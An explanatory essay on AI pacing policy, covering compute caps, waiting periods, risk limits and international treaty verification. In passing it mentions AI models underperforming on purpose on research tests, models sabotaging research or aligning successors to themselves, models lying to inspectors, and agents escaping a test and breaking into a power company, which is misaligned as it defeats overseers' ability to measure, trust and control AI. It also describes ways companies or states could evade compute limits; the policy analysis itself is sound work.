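To let training resume, the Project suggested that each company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips would have at most 5,000 left for everything else, including training its next model. Third-party auditors with extensive access to each company would check these percentages. If no auditors were ready, the Project thought that harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough.

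A company could cheat on the customer share by arranging for an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model and sell it back, or by training on its logs of ordinary customers' conversations. The Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on anything they save while serving customers.

The safety share is harder to police because a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable. The Project would require companies to publish the research they do with this compute, so a company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost and then hand the results to its competitors. But researchers who have to publish everything may avoid experimenting on the company's production code, and their findings may then apply less well to its real models. The Project would start with a minimum safety share of only 5%, exempt code that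 reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve further redactions. If the arrangement produced useful safety work without much capability progress, the minimum would rise to 25%.

Even then, the Project assumed that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective allowance for capability research is about 10% of compute.

A safety minimum on its own may not slow AI, because a company can take the compute from its customers and leave capability research alone. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compared the two sources in an economic model. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers then wait longer for better models. If those models would be valuable enough, taking compute from customers now sacrifices less value. In Gan's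 main case, customer-funded safety work concentrated in the early stages cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger was lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research reduced the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

Gan's regulator had to keep every capability milestone within a deadline, which rules out a long delay, so the result is a weaker argument against slowing down than it looks. The percentages also depend heavily on assumptions about how much danger a given amount of safety compute removes, which nobody has measured.

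Regulators would also need to know whether the shares were working. The Project suggested tracking something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, and tightening the shares if scores rose too fast. A company could train its models to do badly on tests of AI research. Auditors might catch this by training the model further on the same tasks to bring out its hidden ability, or by having other AI models search the company's research records for evidence of it.

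### A cap on research compute

A cap is simpler than a set of minimum shares. The government limits the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, and the company decides what to do with the rest. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement, by a year. They expected a year to be too short to prevent disaster, and wanted governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

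A fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026), explains how the accounting would work:

1. The company logs every computing job, with the chip-hours it used, who ran it, and which model and data it involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, and AI models and staff sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability research.
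3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as something other than capability research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample makes large deceptions risky. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of these projects, 30 random draws would include at least one of them about 96% of the time, though somebody would still have to recognise from its description that it was mislabelled.

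Dean and Larsen worried most about research done on outside compute and about mislabelling, because a company can start doing either without anyone deciding to lie. They thought extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all a company's compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than allowed.

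The effect of a cap depends on how much progress comes from compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, cutting research compute from 64% to 19% of the total would reduce software progress to 58% of its former rate if labour stayed the same. But AI models now do some of that labour and run on the same capped chips. If they did all of it, and their output fell in proportion to compute, progress would drop to 30% of its former rate.

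METR estimated that AI itself caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more compute for their experiments. When Tadepalli allowed for this, AI's share fell below half, which makes a limit on compute look more effective.

A percentage cap also loosens as a company buys more chips. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company that had to cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute would have as much research compute as before within about 17 months. To prevent this, the government could lower the percentage regularly or limit the absolute amount of research compute.

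### Restricting which models can do AI research

The government could restrict the AI models that help with AI research instead of limiting research compute. The Project proposed that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A variant, which it calls a freeze, would ban any model above a fixed capability level from AI research.

An age limit delays when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or align its successor to itself. It may also let the public use a new model before the company's research department does, so outsiders could notice problems first. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much has little reason to oppose the rule, since if they are right it would hardly slow anything.

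Amodei's *waiting period*, a shorter version of the same idea, is a required delay between finishing a model and using it to improve later models. He proposed starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend this substantially. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his description of it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods keep a nuclear reaction from running away by absorbing some of the neutrons that sustain it.

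The proposal has some large exceptions. It applies only to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", so it wouldn't cover minor updates. The only use of that model it forbids is making future frontier models more capable. On that wording, the company could immediately sell the new model, test it, or use it in its legal department or for safety research. It could also continue capability research with its older models. The Project wanted similar exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring in its nine-month rule, but said it would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse.

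Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explained that they would also need audited compute records, because a company could run the new model on chips the auditors don't know about, ask an outside customer to do research with it and pass back the results, or use a rival's newest model instead.

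There could also be disputes over when the wait starts. A reader of the Project's August post noted that it is hard to say when training ends, since developers often keep adjusting a model after they first use it. If every adjustment restarted the wait, a company might put off a useful safety fix. If none did, it could finish a weak version early and improve it during the wait. The reader also worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment.

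Small updates may be an even easier way around the rule. Suppose the law defines "significantly greater" as a 10% improvement over the last model that completed its waiting period. A company could release a 9% improvement without waiting. If the law instead compared each model only with the one just before it, eight such releases would roughly double the model's capability without triggering the rule.

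### A worked example of the waiting period

Suppose each new generation of model takes six months of work at the initial research speed, and each finished model makes research 1.5 times faster once the company can use it. The table shows how many months after the start each generation would be ready.

| Generation | No wait | Three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 14.7 |
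| 4 | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 19.2 |

Without a wait, researchers start using the first model immediately and finish the second in four months, at month 10. With a three-month wait, they work at the original speed from month 6 to month 9 and complete half of the second model. They then use the first model to finish the other half in two months, so the second model is ready at month 11.

The company's four waits before the fifth model is ready total 12 months, but they delay it by only 3.6 months because researchers keep working with the previous model. At first, that model is only one step behind, so each early wait delays development by a third of its length. By the time researchers finish the fourth generation, they are working two steps behind because the third model is still in its waiting period.

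The delay would grow to 6.5 months if the process continued for ten generations, which would take 24.2 months with a wait and 17.7 without one. A nine-month wait, as in the Project's proposal, would delay the fifth generation by eight months instead of 3.6.

The delay also depends on how much AI speeds up research. If each model made research 1.1 times faster, a three-month wait would delay the fifth generation by about one month. If each model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be almost five months. A waiting period therefore causes a longer delay when AI greatly speeds up research, which is the situation its supporters fear most, but it doesn't stop the acceleration.

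### How much time the Project expects these measures to buy

The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model of the same feedback loop. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used it to estimate the effects of Amodei's proposal and of two steps Anthropic had taken on its own: a 14-day wait and a six-week delay to pretraining. Gould and Bostock ran the model separately to estimate how much superintelligence would be delayed. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's estimate for a compute cap.

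| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI can do all AI research | about 2 months |
| | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI can do all AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
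| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

The six-week delay has so little effect because it happens once and the rest of the research continues. When the training run starts, it can use methods that improved during those six weeks. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this delay.

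In September Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock concluded that his waiting period would gain far less. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that AI was six generations away from a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the example above suggests that they would delay progress by less. Lifland called the effect "non-negligible" and the practice useful, but also wanted a longer wait.

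Gould and Bostock used the same model as the Project, so their results don't independently confirm the Project's. In his estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's exemption for models that are not significantly more capable would shorten the delay.

The model's basic assumption is that AI speeds up both coding and the choice of experiments, and that faster research produces better AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when AI will automate coding. They measure how quickly the extra speed that AI gives software engineers doubles, and extend the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5, and one doubling makes them twice as fast. They had previously relied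 on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would mean full automation.

Lifland said that the uncertainty was high and that the published delays were medians of wide distributions. The Project's dates have moved a lot. In August, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times faster by November. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings at Anthropic implied a speedup of that size. Their methods then gave central dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for an AI that can fully replace human AI researchers. Group members' estimates of the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

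A single disputed assumption can move the dates even further. ronbodkin's version of the model separates research skills that are easy to measure, such as making a method work at a larger scale, from the harder judgement of whether a result has value. AI that beats top experts at almost everything arrives in June 2027 if both improve at the Project's rate, but in February 2029 if the judgement improves at a sixth of that rate. This 20-month difference is several times the delay from Amodei's waiting period.

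Comparing two runs of the same model removes some of this error, because a mistake about the starting point affects both. It doesn't remove errors about how strongly AI speeds up its own development, because a waiting period works by weakening that effect. The ranking of the measures is therefore more believable than the number of days. A single delay to training has little effect, a repeated wait has more, and a tight cap on research compute probably has the most.

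### A maximum level of risk

The limits on compute and on models reduce danger indirectly, by slowing development. The fourth option in the Project's August post limits the danger itself. Each company would make a safety case for its planned work, and outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance of an irreversible AI takeover over the coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and stop any work that would take a company's estimated risk above the limit.

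The Project suggested limiting the risk of AI takeover from each company to roughly 1% a month. It assumed that AI development at full speed would take 18 months to get from automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of takeover during that time. It guessed that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States, and divided the remaining risk among three companies.

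The Project admits that this limit is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. A monthly limit also doesn't cap the total risk. If three companies each used their full allowance, the chance of disaster would reach 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30. A government that lengthened the transition would therefore have to lower the monthly limit, or the extra time could increase the total risk.

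The assessors' estimates would be hard to check. If the true risk were 1% a month at each of three companies, there would be a 70% chance of getting through a year without a disaster. At 3%, the chance would still be 33%, so a year without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the lower estimate was better. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. If a chief executive lost the power to switch off the company's own data centre, that would be an early sign but a debatable one, and by the time a clearer sign appeared, governments might have lost the power to intervene. METR already assesses companies' risks, but the report the Project cites gives no numerical estimate.

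If the assessors were good, though, a company could raise its limit on speed by becoming safer. It might choose a more expensive design that keeps the model's reasoning readable to people, or give a named employee the authority to withdraw a model that misbehaves. A compute cap wouldn't reward either step. The obvious way to evade a risk limit is to persuade the assessors that the danger is small, and companies would have a lot of money and expertise to help them do it.

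### Compute limits or safety cases

According to Lifland, Amodei considers capping research compute less promising than blocking the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless the developer's safety and security have improved to match. This fits Amodei's view that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, whether they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A compute cap slows careful and careless companies equally, and a careless one can still do something dangerous with the 15% it is allowed.

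Hubinger also leans toward blocking companies from using a new model internally, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments, rather than moving their compute to other work.

In August the AI Futures Project largely agreed with them about the ideal, calling a well-run system of safety cases its best guess at the right form of regulation. It said that a constant limit on research compute provides most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, but that extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and better models can help with safety research. By 1 December, however, the Project had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which Lifland cited against Amodei's position.

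The August post warned that a poor system of safety cases could be worse than simpler limits. Lifland thought contested judgement calls were unavoidable given the present state of the science, but still wanted the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative was to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

Compute limits also leave less room for the political favouritism that worries Amodei. A company would struggle to prove that an official had rejected its safety case out of bias. A percentage limit on compute, however, applies to every company, and an official who took a bribe would have to overlook a breach that other people could measure.

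A third argument against blocking only training runs is that a company's researchers may keep developing better methods while it waits for permission to train. Lifland calls this build-up of unused methods a "software overhang". Capabilities could jump as soon as the government approved the run, and a thief could steal the methods in the meantime. The argument is weaker against Amodei's whole plan, since his waiting period would also slow some of the research.

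Amodei's side can reply that the Project's preferred number is arbitrary, since nothing makes 15% safer than 20%, and that a government might keep the cap in place long after the danger had passed. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, proposed a compromise in which the government would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company would have to shift resources towards customers, new applications or safety work only if it crossed a threshold. This avoids slowing AI unnecessarily, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold. The Project feared that by the time everyone agreed AI had automated coding, it might already have passed a more dangerous milestone.

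The effect of a safety-case rule depends on who has the burden of proof. If training must stop until a developer shows that the monthly risk is below 1%, the rule could amount to a pause, because it is much easier to be 80% sure that a model isn't secretly working against its developers than to be 99% sure. The rule may never stop anything if training can continue until the government shows that it is dangerous. A compute cap limits training either way, so it makes more sense as the first measure. Developers could then use safety cases to earn exemptions once assessors have a track record that people can judge.

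A cap could also be combined with a waiting period that restricts which models may do research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the Project's researchers, elifland and romeo (2026), rated caps as similar to or slightly better than waiting periods. They would ideally use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period matters more as AI takes over the work. They thought the choice was close enough that campaigners should back whichever one politicians are more likely to accept.

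In August, the Project's members disagreed about whether to impose tight limits immediately or wait until AI was close to automating coding, but they all wanted companies to start practising with mild limits. By December, after their forecasts had moved forward, Lifland was arguing for a pause on AI research as soon as possible.

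## International limits and whether they can be enforced

A national cap or waiting period applies only in the country that adopts it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but other countries did not, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A lasting limit therefore has to be international. Even if China agreed to one, each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

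### Three proposals

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the strictest and most detailed proposal. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a size that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. Countries could keep using those models, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further. Any run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone whose linked chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to register the chips and keep them in a monitored building. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

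The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a looser deal, Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 but lets AI keep improving under supervision. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites. AI would grow quickly in the early 2030s, then companies would pause at models as capable as human geniuses while researchers worked on alignment. In the scenario, this deal comes before any serious American regulation, though the AI Futures Project has since said it may be better to start with domestic regulation.

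Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants to ban superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asked the United States to ban it domestically and then build a coalition of countries that would check on one another. The essay names no limit on compute, but Miotti had earlier co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed one. ControlAI has also drafted a British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, as a first step towards a treaty. The bill includes much of the detail missing from the essay.

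| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Miotti and ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Superintelligence, large training runs, and research that leads towards it | Superintelligence until about 2040 | Superintelligence; the British bill adds automated AI research |
| Threshold | 10²⁴ operations for a new model, 10²³ for further training of an old one | A pause at the level of human geniuses | No number; the bill asks whether a model could defeat the state |
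| Inspection | Chip register, inspectors on site, staff interviews, surprise visits | Audited data centres that each side can check | Watching the chip supply and satellite images; compute suppliers record their customers |
| Penalties | Sanctions and loss of chips, then sabotage or military strikes | Destruction of chips installed since the deal | Sanctions and export controls against countries; up to life in prison under the bill |
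| Exceptions | Existing models, medical AI, self-driving cars, safety tests | Supervised development | Specialised applications |
| End | Years of success in alignment research, expert consensus, and strong controls on misuse | Superintelligence in 2040 | None stated in the essay |

Miotti has described the ban as narrow, saying in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that it would leave "many benign specialised AI applications" alone. The British bill is broader than that suggests. It covers any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. It also criminalises work on getting AI to do AI research with little human direction, with the same maximum penalties as for building superintelligence: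 life imprisonment for a person, and £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for a company. Frontier companies are already automating their research, so some of their current work would probably be illegal.

The American equivalent has a similar problem. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office, a new agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and destroy any superintelligence. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by its sponsors' own account, the bill would ban traits that AI already in use has. A definition broad enough to cover superintelligence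 early will tend to cover some existing models too, but a definition that requires proof that a model can overpower a government would apply too late. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but they set their limit as a number of operations because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the British one on 8 September 2026, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but it did not rule out narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that bills from individual members very rarely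 pass.

### What leaders asked for at the United Nations

Two weeks later, world leaders at the UN General Assembly asked for much less than a ban. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, lists the main events. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

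Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, welcomed the calls but wanted measures that governments could enforce: licences, criminal liability for executives, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and exclusion from the market for companies that break the rules. Any country or bloc with enough customers could exclude companies from its market without a treaty.

The United States and China also set up a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026. Scher and colleagues had recommended one as an immediate step for governments. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call could persuade Beijing that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline helps with accidents that both sides want to contain, but it doesn't limit either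 country's AI development, and an official could lie over it to hide a secret project.

### The case that nobody could enforce a limit

GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* argues that cheap copying, open-source development and low barriers to entry could spread AI beyond anyone's control. An expert cited by CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing AI could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties.

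There is a strong argument that international limits on AI would be hard to enforce. A model is a file, which a thief can copy in hours. Smugglers already move chips past export controls. A developer can spread training over many small sites, and a better training method can exist entirely in somebody's head. A government that wants to cheat also controls the police, customs officers and electricity records that inspectors would rely on. These problems make each other worse, because a project that starts with a stolen model and a better method needs fewer smuggled chips. Inspectors would also have to stop every attempt to cheat, because one success would be enough to defeat the limits.

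### Copied models

Inspectors cannot recall a model once its developer has published it. The MIRI draft accepts this and instead tries to stop people from improving old models. A copy is only as capable as the original, so copying is a serious objection to a limit only if somebody has trained a dangerous model before the limit takes effect. The possibility of copying is therefore a reason to set limits early.

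It may already be late for the MIRI draft. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Since then, METR has found that AI accounts for much of the speed-up in Anthropic's research. Inspectors would therefore have to check whether anyone was training new models and also what permitted models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder. People may also find better ways of prompting an old model, which raises its abilities without any training.

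### Smuggled chips and a worked example

The supply of new chips is unusually easy to monitor. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered building, and owners would give 14 days' notice before moving one. A broken chip would still count as working until somebody certified its destruction.

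Limits are harder to enforce on chips that people already own. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, most likely around 140,000. A treaty in which China promised to help find the chips might reduce smuggling, but only if China kept its promise.

The number of hidden chips matters because even a small cluster can do a lot of training. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen chips do 6.4 × 10¹⁵, so they need 1.56 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years, to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. (Scher and colleagues say two years, because they assume less precise arithmetic that the chips can do faster.) Larger clusters get there much sooner:

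| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard the site is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Allowed without registration |
| 100 | 9.5 months | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |

Satellites and electricity records work well for the bottom two rows. Miotti noted that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. But 1,000 chips with their cooling use roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,200 American homes, and would fit inside an ordinary warehouse. A cheat could therefore exceed the ceiling with equipment that isn't visible from space. Inspectors would have to find these middle-sized clusters through sales records, tip-offs and police work.

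A higher ceiling would be much easier to enforce. If intelligence agencies can find any site with 10,000 chips, a hidden site would have to be smaller than that, and 10,000 chips can do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. Negotiators could verify a ceiling at that level fairly well, but it would be 30 times higher than MIRI's, so it would allow more capable models and leave a smaller safety margin.

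### Training over many sites

Data centres normally train models on chips with very fast connections between them. One proposed safeguard is to connect chips with slow cables, so that they can run a finished model but can't easily train a new one. Better methods of long-distance training would weaken this safeguard. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on machines spread over three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations, which is above the level at which MIRI's inspectors would have to approve the run.

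Someone trying to evade the limits could put 16 chips at each of 100 sites. Even if distance cut their efficiency by nine-tenths, the chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in six months, and they would cost about $50 million. The draft forbids this because it defines chips that work together over a network as one cluster. It also bans research on training methods that would work outside monitored buildings. But no single site would have enough chips to need registration, so inspectors would have to notice the purchases or the traffic between the sites. The draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" by governments to monitor chip sales. A register of every AI chip would close much of this gap, but it would create a lot more paperwork for small owners.

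### Research that leaves no trace

Interviews are the main proposed way to check on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview many of them, track where they work, and offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation. American and Chinese officials would arrange the interviews, but the researcher's own government could send an observer, which could discourage researchers in a police state from answering honestly.

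Large projects are more vulnerable to whistleblowers than small ones. If each worker has a one in 500 chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, a project with 500 workers has a 63% chance of exposure within the year, but a project with 20 workers has only a 4% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and inspectors can't expect honest answers from the models if they interview them afterwards. The AI systems doing the research would still need chips to run on, so inspectors would have to rely even more on finding hidden compute.

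Research also matters because it reduces the compute a cheat needs. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how this trend would affect a fixed ceiling if the research continued.

| Years of progress | Operations needed to match a model trained with 10²⁴ today | Time on 16 chips |
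|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 days |

By the fifth year, anyone with 16 chips could train a match for today's largest permitted model in a week without asking for approval. Training at the ceiling would then be equivalent to using 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. To keep the original protection, the treaty would have to lower the 16-chip allowance to five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

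This is why they also want to ban the research. If the ban slowed progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, the required compute would fall by a factor of less than four over five years, instead of 243. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind modern language models alone reduced the required compute by a factor of about seven. Progress may also have sped up since 2025, now that AI does some of the research. Plan A assumes it will take about ten years before developers could use compute that nobody can track, while Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

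### A state that cheats

Smuggled chips, scattered training sites and secret research are easier to deal with if governments help to find them. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let each country request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 visits a year per country. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each visit unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A veto under the MIRI draft would at least look suspicious, and both countries' intelligence agencies would continue their own searches.

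Hidden chips threaten the two plans differently. MIRI wants to prevent anyone from crossing an absolute limit, so even a small hidden stock is dangerous. Plan A's supporters expect to miss some chips, but argue that a secret project using them couldn't keep up with the supervised companies. That argument is weakest in the mid-2030s, when the supervised companies would pause. If a secret project controlled the untracked 1.5% of the world's compute, it could do as much computing during a three-year pause as the whole world does in 16 days. That is more than three times what a company would use to train a model on 5% of the world's chips for three months. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects and calls for more work on how to detect them.

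If a country is caught breaking the limits, the others have to decide how to respond. Scher and colleagues would begin with sanctions and eventually permit cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres, citing the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. Those threats might deter a small country, but they are much less believable against the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A's more inventive answer. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or each could build its data centres in a third country, such as Mongolia for the Americans and Canada for the Chinese, where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. Neither safeguard would cover a secret data centre, and a country might hesitate to run its economy on chips that its main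 rival can switch off.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* disputes Plan A's claim that its verification would be "trustless", because countries would still have to trust the first count of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. That is true, but arms control has never required zero trust, only that cheating be risky enough for honest countries to stay in.

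### Which tools exist already

| Tool | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Sales records and a small number of factories to watch | A reliable count of chips already sold |
| Data-centre inspection | Cameras, seals and resident inspectors, as at nuclear plants | A way to recognise banned work without revealing secrets |
| Power and satellite monitoring | Good methods for sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Any way to single out small sites |
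| Hardware that reports its use | Security features that owners can probably bypass | Chips that resist tampering by a government |
| Staff interviews | Practice from nuclear inspections | Protection for witnesses in police states |

Reporting hardware needs the most development. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand secret cheating by a government, and had seen little progress towards one by late 2025. They hope engineers could retrofit existing chips within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. The supporters of Plan A also allow one or two years to develop their methods. Money is not the main obstacle, since these supporters estimate that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more.

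Until the hardware is ready, inspectors could use cruder methods, such as rerunning a sample of jobs to check that the owner described them honestly. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the MIRI draft would require its owner to switch it off, which is easy to verify but expensive.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing by the UN's scientific advisers, also considers compute one of the most promising things to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics and still finds workable approaches for some agreements. It considers detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons much less promising, since few armed forces would let a rival examine such devices. A limit on training in large data centres is therefore one of the easier AI agreements to verify,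 though a low ceiling would also require inspectors to find small clusters.

### What arms control suggests

Supporters of international limits often point out that governments have controlled dangerous technologies before. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

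Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to AI for controls on supply. In 2000 Bill Joy worried that AI had no equivalent of uranium. Advanced chips now come fairly close, because they are expensive, traceable and made in very few factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, so inspection on this scale is possible. But unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given model has fallen by two-thirds every year.

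Nuclear treaties have also survived failures that an AI treaty might not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb despite sanctions. Most people still regard the treaty as a success. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so by their standard an AI treaty with the same record would be a disaster. Negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they couldn't reliably detect them. An AI treaty could similarly leave out small training runs, but only while those runs remain harmless.

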